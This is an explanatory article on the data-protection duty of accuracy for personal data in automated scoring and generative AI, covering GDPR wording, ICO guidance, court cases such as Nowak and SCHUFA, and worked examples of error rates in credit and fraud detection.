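# Accuracy of personal data in automated systems and generative AI: what data-protection law requires and how regulators have applied it

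## What does "accurate" mean in data-protection law, and what does it mean to engineers?

In data-protection law, accuracy is a duty that organisations owe to the people whose information they use, while engineers use the word for a measure of how often a system is right. Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, runs a system that states whether each of its 100 tenants is behind with the rent. The system is right about 99 of them but lists the hundredth, Mr Baker, as a debtor, although he has paid. Engineers would correctly call this system 99% accurate. Data-protection law also applies to the individual statement about Mr Baker, which is false even though the other 99 are correct.

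The main legal text is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a living human being and not a company, and calls that person the data subject. The information need not be true, since the regulation also provides for correcting inaccurate personal data. The false claim that Mr Baker owes rent is therefore his personal data. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data (here the housing association), and it is legally responsible for them. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, disclosing and erasing them.

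In this field, a regulator is a public authority that enforces data-protection law. The United Kingdom has the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Italy the Garante and Ireland the Data Protection Commission (DPC). When a case against a company crosses borders within the EU, one regulator acts as the lead authority, normally the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment.

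An inference is a conclusion about a person that a system or a human derives from other data, for instance that a tenant with three late payments will probably pay late again. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can answer questions by doing so. ChatGPT is an application built on such models. When a language model presents a false statement as fact, engineers call it a hallucination. The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that offers or uses an application built on it, though one company can be both.

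### The legal duty, clause by clause

In data-protection law, the accuracy principle is the duty to keep personal data correct. The GDPR sets it out in a single sentence, Article 5(1)(d), and almost every phrase in that sentence affects what the duty requires.

The GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate" but, as the ICO points out, does not define the word. In UK law, section 205 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so correct data can still be inaccurate if they mislead. For example, a note that a tenant "faced eviction proceedings in 2024" can mislead if it omits that the court dismissed the case. The ICO's *Use accurate personal information*, part of its code for journalists, paraphrases the test as "correct or not misleading". This is looser than the statutory test, because under the statute data must be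 both. The phrase "matter of fact" makes the test harder to apply to predictions and opinions, which may be neither true nor false when someone records them.

Anyone checking whether a statement is accurate must first settle what it means. Mondaq's *Inaccurate personal data* describes an English High Court claim over articles on the Wall Street Journal's website, whose subjects said the information about them was inaccurate and out of date. The court treated the meaning of the disputed data as a preliminary issue, drawing on principles of defamation law. Language models produce ordinary prose, which often needs this kind of interpretation, whereas a database entry such as a date of birth seldom does.

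The data must also be kept up to date "where necessary", a condition that exempts records describing the past. According to the ICO's code for journalists, later events do not make a statement inaccurate if it was correct when made. A report that Mr Baker was in arrears in March remains correct after he pays in April, so long as readers can tell that it concerns March. An entry headed "current arrears" must be updated when he pays, because the association acts on it as a description of his present situation.

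Where data are inaccurate, the controller must take "every reasonable step" to correct them. The ICO expects a controller to do more to check and correct data used for significant decisions about someone than data used where the stakes are trivial. The association would have to work harder on an arrears list that leads to eviction notices than on a mailing list for the tenants' newsletter. The ICO also lets a controller count checks it made before the data subject complained towards this duty.

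The controller judges inaccuracy "having regard to the purposes" for which it processes the data. An age band of 30 to 39 may be good enough for planning a playground but useless for calculating a pension. One of the main disputes about generative AI is now how far this phrase helps the provider of a chatbot, which people use for purposes that nobody listed in advance.

Finally, the inaccurate data must be "erased or rectified without delay". Rectification means correcting or completing the data, and under Article 16 a data subject can demand it. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)* stresses that a controller must also correct or erase inaccurate data on its own initiative. If a member of staff notices the mistake about Mr Baker, the association has to act even if he never hears of it.

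The sentence combines a standard for the data with a duty of effort for the controller, and how they fit together is open to argument. Read literally, it might seem to put a controller in breach as soon as it holds a false fact, however careful it has been. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), a chapter of its guidance on AI, describes the principle as requiring organisations to take all reasonable steps to make sure that the data are not incorrect or misleading, so that reasonable effort qualifies the whole duty. The statement about Mr Baker is inaccurate on either reading, but on the ICO's, whether the association has broken the law depends on what it did to prevent such errors and what it does once it learns of this one. The association has to show that it complied, because Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for compliance and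 requires it to be able to demonstrate it.

Recent reforms have not changed this wording. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in 2025 the UK Parliament amended Article 5 of its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. The amendments concern the purposes for which organisations may reuse data, and point (d) is unchanged. The European Commission has also proposed amendments. According to a summary by a law firm, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the change to Article 5 again concerns the reuse of data, but the proposal would also clarify the definition of personal data. That could matter a good deal, because the accuracy principle applies only to personal data. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise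 privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament were to start once its members had also agreed a position.

### A rule written for stored records

The accuracy principle is more than three decades older than the GDPR. In September 1980, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted non-binding privacy guidelines that served as a model for many national laws. The guidelines defined personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. Paragraph 8 recommended that personal data be "accurate, complete and kept up-to-date" to the extent necessary for the purposes for which it was to be used.

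According to an explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2001) reprinted with the guidelines, the data-quality requirements go no further than the data's purpose requires, so historians, archives and long-running social studies may keep old data as they are. The memorandum adds that applying this test will often involve asking whether inaccurate or outdated data could harm the person concerned. Another paragraph of the guidelines gave individuals a right to challenge data about themselves and, if they succeeded, to have the data erased, rectified, completed or amended. Pairing a duty on the record-keeper with a right for the individual therefore dates from 1980 at the latest. The OECD (2013) left the wording of the data-quality paragraph unchanged when it revised the guidelines.

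A binding treaty followed within months. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (Convention 108) for signature in January 1981. Article 5 requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", a phrase that the GDPR later adopted and the modernised *Convention 108+* retains. The OECD had made accuracy depend on purpose, but the convention requires accuracy without condition and qualifies only the duty to update. The GDPR makes purpose relevant again when the controller must decide which data are inaccurate enough to need correcting.

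The drafters of the accuracy principle had computer files in mind. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) lists payroll, social security records and medical files as examples of stored information that organisations use to make decisions about people. According to the report, those responsible for such files should maintain the quality of the information in them. The convention calls the responsible party the "controller of the file". The principle works well for a payroll file because a clerk can compare an entry with the employee's contract and overwrite it if it is wrong, and everyone who consults the file afterwards sees the correction. A language model generates a new answer each time someone asks, so it is much less obvious what to overwrite.

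### How the ICO separated the two meanings

Engineers measure accuracy by counting. They set aside a collection of examples whose correct answers they already know, keep these out of the data from which the system learns, run the system on them and compare:

statistical accuracy = number of correct outputs ÷ number of cases tested

Engineers compare a system's outputs with verified facts, which they call the ground truth. The ICO gives the example of a tool for detecting malignant tumours, which developers can test on patients whose outcomes they know. Other tasks may have no ground truth. If a system sorts social media posts into offensive and inoffensive, the "correct" answers are the opinions of the people who labelled the test posts, and a high score shows only that the system's answers match those opinions. Even with a reliable ground truth, a single percentage can make a system look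 better than it is. In another ICO example, 90% of the messages in an inbox are spam, so a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine messages through. Engineers have other measures that separate kinds of error, and these matter most for systems that score or sort people.

The ICO reserves "accuracy" for the accuracy principle of data-protection law and uses "statistical accuracy" for the accuracy of an AI system itself, because the word has different meanings in the two fields. Both meanings can apply to the same output, since many of the answers that AI systems give are personal data. For example, when a social network infers a user's age or interests from what the user clicks on, the inference is one of the cases engineers count when they measure the system's statistical accuracy, and the accuracy principle also applies to it because it is information about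 an individual.

The ICO expressly says that an AI system need not be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the accuracy principle, although the principle applies to personal data both as inputs and as outputs. A manager could misread the legal requirement as a ban on any mistake by an AI system, because the law and engineers use the same word. A good test score also does not prove that the organisation has met its duty to each person. The ICO tells organisations to allow for the possibility that an individual inference is wrong, to consider how a wrong inference would affect any decision that relies on it, and to keep a record when they find that an inference came from inaccurate data.

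Statistical accuracy also matters legally, though mostly under the GDPR's fairness principle rather than its accuracy principle. The ICO explains fairness as handling data in ways that people would reasonably expect and without unjustified harm to them. An organisation may breach this principle if it makes inferences about people with a system that is wrong too often for the task. The ICO used to cover statistical accuracy in its chapter on lawfulness, fairness and transparency. In March 2023 it moved the material to a new chapter on accuracy, but said that statistical accuracy remained key to fairness. The guidance as a whole has been under review since the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so this arrangement may change again.

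In 2024 the ICO applied both terms to generative AI. Its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a consultation on training data and model outputs, gives the example of an organisation that uses a model to summarise customer complaints. The summary needs statistical accuracy, meaning it must reflect the documents well, and legal accuracy, meaning it must contain correct information about the customer. The example is useful, but it stretches the term "statistical accuracy", because a rate needs many cases and faithfulness to a document can be judged from one summary. A summary can also be faithful to a complaint file and still contain incorrect information about the customer, if the file itself gets the customer's history wrong.

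### Input, output and statistical accuracy

That last possibility requires a finer division than the ICO's two terms. Input accuracy means that the personal data going into a system are correct, whether they come from records it reads, text the model learned from, the user's prompt or documents the system retrieves before answering. Output accuracy means that what the system states or infers about a particular person is correct. Statistical accuracy remains the engineers' measure of how often a system is correct over many cases.

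Any of these can fail while the other two hold. In the table below, each tenant owed £900 for March and paid it on time.

| Tenant | Payment in the association's record | System's statement about the tenant | System's rate in testing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Adler | £950 (wrong) | Not in arrears (true) | 99 in 100 | Input accuracy |
| Mr Baker | £900 (correct) | In arrears (false) | 99 in 100 | Output accuracy |
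| Ms Clark | £900 (correct) | Not in arrears (true) | 60 in 100 | Statistical accuracy |

Ms Adler owed £900 and paid it, but her record shows a payment of £950. Either amount clears the debt, so the error makes no immediate difference. The entry is still inaccurate personal data, and if the association later uses it to calculate a refund, it will pay her £50 too much. Someone has to correct the record, because improving the system won't change what was entered.

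By contrast, the association could audit every payment in its files, find them all correct and still list Mr Baker as a debtor, because the error arises when the system produces the statement from the record. Making the system more accurate overall may not help him either. If developers raise the number of tenants it gets right from 990 in 1,000 to 995, he benefits only if he is one of the additional five. He needs the association to correct the statement about him and stop the system from producing it again.

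Ms Clark has nothing to correct, because the statement about her and the record behind it are both true. But the association is relying on a system that gets four tenants in ten wrong, and under the ICO's guidance that is a fairness problem even before anyone examines an individual case. The kinds of accuracy are less independent in this row than in the other two. Statistical accuracy measures how often a system's outputs are correct, so a poor rate means that the system produced false results for other people, at least in the test, even though the statement about Ms Clark is true.

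With a language model, all three become harder to check. The inputs include more training text than anyone could read, and whatever a user types, which may itself be false. The ICO holds that if inaccurate training data contribute to inaccurate outputs, and those outputs have consequences for individuals, the developer and the deployer are both likely to be in breach of the accuracy principle. But in the same consultation it asked organisations for evidence on how to assess and measure that relationship, which suggests that in 2024 it had no established method to recommend. A hallucination closely resembles Mr Baker's row, since a model can produce a false statement about someone even if every sentence about that person in its training text was correct. The rate depends heavily on the questions in the test. A model that answers nearly every question about heads of government correctly may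 do far worse on questions about private tenants, so Mr Baker could not use a score on the first kind of test to predict what the model will produce when someone types in his name.

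## When is a prediction or an opinion about a person inaccurate?

Mr Baker had either paid his rent or not, so anyone with his bank statements could check the system's output about him. Predictions are harder to check. Suppose a lender records a 12% chance that a customer, Ms Evans, will default on her loan (fail to repay it) within two years, and she makes every payment during that time. Her payments alone do not show that the record was inaccurate, because a 12% chance of default is also an 88% chance of no default.

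Ms Evans's repayments do not show that her score was wrong. If the lender's scores are well calibrated, meaning that the percentages match how often customers default, about 120 of every 1,000 customers with a score of 12% will default and 880 will repay. Ms Evans was one of the 880. A default would not have shown the score to be wrong either, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Statistical accuracy concerns how closely the scores match outcomes across many customers.

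The record could still be wrong in other ways. The lender's file might include a missed payment by another customer with the same name, and without it the same model would have given Ms Evans 5%. The program might have read her monthly income as her annual income, so that 12% is not the result the lender's own method would give with the correct figure. An employee might have recorded the score as "defaulter: yes", which would turn a 12% chance into a false statement of fact. Even without any of these errors, the lender might have relied on poor grounds, for instance that people who shop where she does tend to default.

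The false missed payment and the entry "defaulter: yes" are both inaccurate personal data on any reading of the law. Lawyers disagree most about predictions or opinions based on poor grounds, because every recorded fact can be true and the arithmetic correct.

The European regulators' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018) cover a very similar case. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or reliability. In the example, a surgery's computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never gets the disease, because it states only that the patient is more likely to get it, which may be statistically correct. The patient can still add a supplementary statement, perhaps with the result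 of a more advanced system that used more data.

The guidelines tell controllers to consider accuracy when they collect data, analyse them, build a profile and apply it to someone. They also apply the rights to rectification and erasure to both a predictive score and the data behind it, so Ms Evans could dispute the missed payment and the 12% that the lender calculated from it. She could also object if the lender used the old score two years later to judge a new application, because her repayments are relevant to her present risk even though they do not disprove the earlier estimate.

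### Exam answers and the purpose of data

The guidelines do not bind courts. The leading judgment on assessments of people is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam for the fourth time in 2009. He challenged the result unsuccessfully, then asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. It sent him 17 documents but not his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that exam scripts were not generally personal data. The Irish Supreme Court referred the question of whether they were to the Court of Justice.

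The Court held that both the candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are his personal data. The definition covers "opinions and assessments" as well as objective facts, if the information is linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comments are about the candidate's performance, are meant to evaluate it, and may affect whether he can enter the profession. By the same reasoning, a credit score is personal data, because it describes Ms Evans, the lender produced it to assess her, and it may lead the lender to refuse her a loan.

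Exam answers are personal data, but the Court held that a candidate cannot have wrong answers corrected. It held that whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which the controller collected them, and an exam is meant to find out what the candidate knew at the time. Wrong answers show this, so they are not inaccurate data. The Court thus used the purpose to decide whether data are inaccurate at all, and not only whether the controller must correct them. The case arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the wording on accuracy is nearly the same.

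Exam records can still be inaccurate in other ways. The Court's examples were mixed-up scripts that attributed one candidate's answers to another, lost cover sheets that left the answers incomplete, and comments that did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. The last example is the closest to Ms Evans's score, but it covers only comments that misrecord what the examiner thought. If an examiner writes "does not understand depreciation" next to a good answer, the comment accurately records the examiner's opinion. The judgment leaves open whether the candidate could call the comment inaccurate because the examiner was mistaken.

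The purpose test can also help the person concerned. *Deldits* (2025) involved a transgender man whom Hungary had granted refugee status but registered as female. The Court of Justice applied the test from *Nowak* and indicated that, if the entry was meant to identify him, it should refer to the gender he lived in, not the one assigned to him at birth.

### Can an opinion be inaccurate because its grounds are poor?

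Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, argue that the accuracy principle does and should apply to opinions, though some commentators hold that it does not. They treat "opinion" and "inference" as the same thing, whether a human or an algorithm produces it, and define it as an assertion reached by applying an interpretative framework to known facts to derive new facts that are probably true. Under this definition, a statement based on no facts would be a fiction rather than an opinion.

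This definition is useful because it lets one examine the parts of an opinion separately. In the lender's case, the facts are Ms Evans's income and payment history, and the framework is the model that turns them into the 12% figure. A payment wrongly recorded as missed is an error of fact, while a model that infers default risk from where someone shops may be a poor framework.

Inferred emotions may rest on a doubtful framework. According to *EU law and emotion data* (2023), the accuracy principle applies to data from "affective computing", systems that infer emotions from signals such as speech or bodily measurements. A system may label a job applicant "anxious" from a perfect recording of their voice, even though the link between voice and emotion is of questionable reliability. The paper describes "severe tension" between such inferences and the accuracy principle. It adds that an employer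 that does not collect the data directly from the applicant need only give notice of the category, "emotion data", and not the emotion detected. An applicant who has only that notice does not know which emotion was inferred, and so does not know what to dispute.

The hardest cases are those in which a prediction comes from a reputable method but is still wrong about one person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a calibrated score can be wrong in this way without being statistically inaccurate, and that the drafters of the GDPR did not write the accuracy principle for probabilities. I think it is safer to conclude only that the principle clearly covers the facts behind a prediction and how the controller records it, and less clearly covers the reasoning in between.

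### Recording a guess as a guess

Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies to police and criminal justice authorities in place of the GDPR. Article 7 requires member states to provide for personal data based on facts to be distinguished, "as far as possible", from personal data based on personal assessments. For example, a police file should clearly distinguish an officer's belief that someone belongs to a gang from a conviction. When one authority sends data to another, it must also, as far as possible, include the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate and reliable the data are.

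The directive's preamble applies the same idea to witness statements, which may be subjective and impossible to verify. The accuracy requirement therefore concerns whether the witness made the statement, not whether it is true. If a neighbour mistakenly reported seeing a man at a shop, the record "he was at the shop" would be inaccurate, but "a neighbour reported seeing him at the shop" could still be accurate.

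The GDPR has no equivalent article, but the ICO recommends a similar practice for AI. Many outputs, it observes, are not meant as facts about someone, and a controller should record them as a "statistically informed guess". The record should also state where the data came from and which AI system produced the inference. If an incorrect inference may affect someone, that person can ask the controller to add evidence against it, so that whoever takes a decision sees both. For Ms Evans, the entry might read:

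> The customer's estimated chance of default within two years is 12%. This is a statistically informed guess, not a fact, and was produced by credit model 4 from payment records and declared income. The customer disputes the missed payment of May 2023 and has supplied a bank statement.

This note is much better than "defaulter: yes". A loan officer who reads it can see that the score is an estimate and that one of the facts behind it is disputed, and can check the bank statement before deciding. If the payment record proves wrong, the lender can also see from the note which score it has to recalculate.

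The label makes the record accurate, however, but does little to make the decision sound if nobody acts on it. Suppose the lender's software rejects every applicant with a score above 10%. It will refuse a loan to an applicant who scores 12%, however the score is labelled. An employee who always follows the score will do the same. The ICO expects decision-makers to allow for the possibility that an inference is wrong, but its guidance contains no evidence on how often a label changes their decisions.

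Other rules therefore have to govern the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them (Covington, *EU AI Act and GDPR*, 2025). The article allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then generally demand human intervention and contest the result. A human who merely approves the output is not enough. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) reports that courts and regulators look at whether the human has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and whether staff have learned to consider anything beyond the algorithm's recommendation.

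The Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to credit scores in a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the probability is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

Indian law connects accuracy with decisions more directly, requiring organisations to ensure that personal data are accurate if they are likely to be used in a decision affecting the person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this better suited to inferences than the European wording, because the duty depends on what an organisation does with the data rather than where they came from.

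### The International Baccalaureate grades of 2020

A Norwegian case tested whether a result can be inaccurate because of what an organisation based it on. Grades in the International Baccalaureate (IB), a school qualification, normally depend mainly on final exams. In 2020 the organisation that runs the IB cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and used a model to calculate grades instead. Cyndecka's *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* describes the model's three components: the student's coursework, the grade that teachers predicted, and a "school context" factor drawn from the school's past record. The school factor was the same for every student taking the same subject at the same level in a school, so two students with identical coursework marks and predicted grades could receive different final grades because they went to different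 schools.

Thousands of International Baccalaureate (IB) students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and some lost university places as a result. The IB organisation is based in Switzerland, but the GDPR applies to it when it offers services to people in the European Economic Area, which includes Norway. The Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, investigated and in August 2020 notified the organisation that it intended to order the grades to be redone. Its statement, quoted in The Cat Herder's *we intend to order them to redo the awarding of grades* (2020), called the processing unfair and said that "this year's IB grades are inaccurate".

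According to O'Hare and Amparbeng in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, the authority found the grades insufficiently accurate because the school context might not reflect a student's actual ability or how they would have performed in the exam. It considered the same factor unfair, since a good student at a school with weak past results would receive a lower grade. It also found that the organisation had not explained the model well enough, given how much the grades mattered to students' futures.

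According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the IB organisation denied that its model was an algorithm and said that average scores were in line with earlier years. That does not resolve an individual student's complaint, because the average can be right even when one student's grade is a point too high and another's is a point too low.

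*Nowak* partly supports the authority. A grade is supposed to show what a particular student can do, and the Court's example of inaccurate data in *Nowak* was a candidate being credited with another candidate's answers by mistake. The school factor had a similar effect by design, because it let earlier students' results influence a later student's grade. But the comparison is imperfect, because the IB model also used the student's own work, and past results may improve a prediction if some schools regularly overestimate their students. Nobody could check the grades against exam results, since there were no exams. The authority ultimately objected to the kind of evidence the model used, so better predictions based on the same evidence might not have met its objection.

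The authority gave the organisation until 21 August to respond to its draft decision. On 17 August the organisation announced that it would adjust the results using predicted grades and coursework, as Gulf News' *Board announces decision after students around the world complained about low grades* (2020) reported. It promised that no student would receive a lower grade than before. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) noted six days later that many students were still unhappy. The blog had also pointed out that an order would be hard to confine to Norway, because the model had treated students everywhere the same way.

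The published accounts from that time describe a draft decision and a voluntary adjustment, but no final order. The case therefore shows that a regulator was willing to call a calculated assessment inaccurate because of what it was based on, but it is not a binding precedent.

### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that people need a separate right to challenge the grounds for inferences about them. In their view, data-protection law gives people much more control over the data that organisations collect than over what organisations infer from that data, although the inferences often do more harm. They rely partly on *Nowak* and partly on a 2014 judgment, *YS and Others*, in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. They read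 the two judgments as allowing people to check the information used in an assessment but not, in general, to have the assessment itself reviewed under data-protection law.

Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before using one, the controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable. Ms Evans's lender would have to justify judging her by where she shops, even if that shop's customers do default more often.

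Her lender could object that "reasonable" is too vague a standard. A regulator would have to decide which correlations are acceptable in lending, insurance or recruitment, and people who agree about the statistics may disagree about which are acceptable. The answer may also depend on the sector, so legislators could prefer specific rules on credit or employment to one general right. A company that explains its methods may also reveal trade secrets to competitors, a difficulty Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss. And if Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius are right that the accuracy principle already applies to opinions, part of the proposed right may already exist. Vagueness seems to me the most serious objection, although the law already relies on open standards such as fairness, and the proposal at least specifies what a controller would have to explain.

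Later judgments have moved some way towards Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal. In the SCHUFA case, the Court stated that where national law permits automated scoring, the safeguards must include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies. These safeguards resemble the proposal's requirement of reliable methods, but they do not require the controller to show that a correlation is an acceptable reason for refusing someone a loan.

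In 2025 the Court ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be suitable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

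Such an explanation could show Ms Evans that her score would have been 5% without the missed payment, and she could then have the payment record corrected. If she learned instead that the lender had marked her down for where she shops, the judgment would entitle her to the explanation but not to have that reason removed. Covington discusses further cases on automated decisions that were pending before the Court in October 2025. A year later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still treated how the accuracy principle applies to probabilistic scores as a question awaiting a ruling.

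## How accurate must a system be if it scores or sorts people?

Nobody could tell from Ms Evans's repayments whether her credit score was right. Across thousands of people, however, an organisation can count a system's errors and must then decide how many it can justify. Neither the GDPR nor the ICO gives a figure. The share of all cases a system gets right, which sellers like to quote, is a poor guide when the system is meant to detect something rare.

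### A fraud detector that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a benefits authority pays 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% commit fraud. It buys a fraud-detection system that flags 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the other claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Did not commit fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

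The 4,950 honest claimants whom the system flags are false positives. The 100 fraudsters it misses are false negatives. Engineers use two measures that keep these errors apart:

recall = fraudsters flagged ÷ all fraudsters = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

precision = fraudsters flagged ÷ everyone flagged = 900 ÷ 5,850 = about 15%

Overall accuracy is the share of all results, both flags and clearances, that are correct. Here it is 94,950 out of 100,000, or 94.95%. A manager who hears "95% accurate" may well assume that a flagged claimant is probably guilty, when about 17 in 20 flagged claimants are innocent.

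If 1% of people are fraudsters, a system that flags nobody is 99% accurate, just as a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate when 90% of messages are spam. Compared with the system that flags nobody, a fraud detector gains one correct result for each fraudster it flags and loses one for each honest person it flags. It is therefore more accurate overall only if more than half the people it flags are fraudsters.

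Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If 10% of claimants committed fraud, the same system would flag 9,000 fraudsters and 4,500 honest people, and its precision would rise to 67%. If a vendor tested it on 1,000 known fraudsters and 1,000 honest claimants, it would flag 900 and 50, a precision of about 95%. The vendor could truthfully report that figure, and the authority would still find that only 15% of its own flags were correct.

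Most such systems give each person a score and flag those above a threshold, so the authority can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. Suppose that with a higher threshold the system catches only 60% of fraudsters but wrongly flags just 0.5% of honest claimants. It then flags 600 fraudsters and 495 honest people, so precision is about 55%, but 400 fraudsters escape instead of 100. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to the people flagged. The authority may reasonably accept many false positives if it only asks for a recent payslip, but even 495 may be too many if it stops the payments people live on.

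### Why the ICO treats error rates mainly as a question of fairness

Mr Ford is one of the 4,950. If the authority records him as a fraudster, the entry is false whatever the system's precision. If it labels the flag as a guess, it may still treat him unfairly by acting on it when 17 in 20 such flags are wrong. This is why the ICO deals with error rates mainly under the fairness principle.

The ICO says poor inferences may also conflict with data minimisation, the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. But *Statistical accuracy*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, puts fairness first. It links each testing or monitoring failure it describes to a possible breach of Article 5(1)(a), which contains the fairness principle, and never cites Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle.

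The GDPR makes this connection in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the binding articles but which creates no duties of its own. The recital says that, to ensure fair and transparent processing, a controller that profiles people should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures". The controller should also take measures to correct factors that make personal data inaccurate, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. The recital doesn't define "appropriate" or give an error rate. The SCHUFA judgment drew on this wording when it listed the safeguards that national law must provide for automated scoring.

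A fixed threshold would be hard to defend. A rule requiring 95% overall accuracy would narrowly reject the fraud detector but accept the system that flags nobody. A rule requiring 90% precision would ban a cancer screening tool that sends ten people for a harmless second scan to find one tumour. The ICO therefore expects each organisation to write down target accuracy rates and tolerances for error in its test plan, set minimum criteria for success, and have senior managers sign off the results before launch. One way to test a system is to run it in what the toolkit calls "ghost mode", in which it processes cases but nobody acts on its output.

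This leaves the organisation to set its own standard. An authority under pressure to save money could set a generous tolerance for false positives, meet it, and have all its documents in order. The ICO limits that freedom somewhat by stating that some AI systems are too inaccurate to justify using at all, and by asking organisations to give priority to avoiding the most harmful errors. In its example of software that selects job applicants for interview, a false positive wastes an hour or so of the employer's and the applicant's time, while a false negative denies a qualified applicant the chance of a job. In the benefits case, false positives do the more serious harm to individuals.

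An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. The system wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants overall, but the rate could be 14% in a group that makes up a tenth of honest claimants and 4% among the rest. The totals in the table would be the same, so an authority that measured only the totals would not notice that honest members of the smaller group were more than three times as likely to be wrongly suspected.

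### What a test result leaves out

All of these figures depend on the authority knowing who committed fraud. Its test data probably come from past investigations, so "fraudster" means someone an investigator found to have committed fraud. If investigators focused on certain neighbourhoods, fraud elsewhere will be missing from the data, and a system that reproduces the old pattern will score well. The ICO asks organisations to check how people labelled the test data and to include rare and unusual cases. It suggests having several reviewers label the same cases independently and comparing their answers.

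A system that tested well may also become less accurate because the people it scores, or their behaviour, have changed since the test. Engineers call this drift. Fraudsters may learn what triggers a flag and avoid it, and honest claimants may take up irregular work that resembles the old pattern of fraud. Suppose that after two years the system catches 60% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants. Overall accuracy has fallen by only about three percentage points, to 91.7%, but the number of honest claimants wrongly flagged has risen from 4,950 to 7,920 and precision has dropped to 7%.

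The ICO tells organisations to decide in advance how much a system can deteriorate before they retrain it, and to monitor more often where a wrong output would do more harm. If the skills a job requires tend to change every two years, an employer that scores CVs should expect to assess at least that often whether its system needs retraining. The audit toolkit also suggests running an older decision process alongside the AI system and investigating where their results differ, and keeping earlier versions of a model so the organisation can go back to one.

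Monitoring is hard because an authority normally investigates only the people it has flagged. It learns how many of them were innocent, so it can measure precision, but it doesn't find out about the fraudsters it missed. To estimate recall, it would have to investigate people the system had cleared, and a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain, on average, about one fraudster. A reliable estimate would therefore require investigating thousands of people who had given the authority no reason for suspicion, and that intrusion would itself need a justification.

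Organisations that buy a system have a further problem, because someone else tested it. The ICO says they should examine and test the vendor's claims as part of the purchase and agree on regular reviews afterwards. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) that the rules on automated decisions apply to the controller that uses an output to make a decision, whoever built the tool. The vendor's 95% figure would therefore not be enough for the benefits authority to answer Mr Ford's complaint. It would need to know how many fraudsters were in the vendor's test data and how often the system errs on the authority's own claimants.

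### What regulators have punished

In the best-known cases, regulators did not set a maximum error rate. They acted against organisations that had not checked their data or systems, or had given people no way to challenge a score that harmed them.

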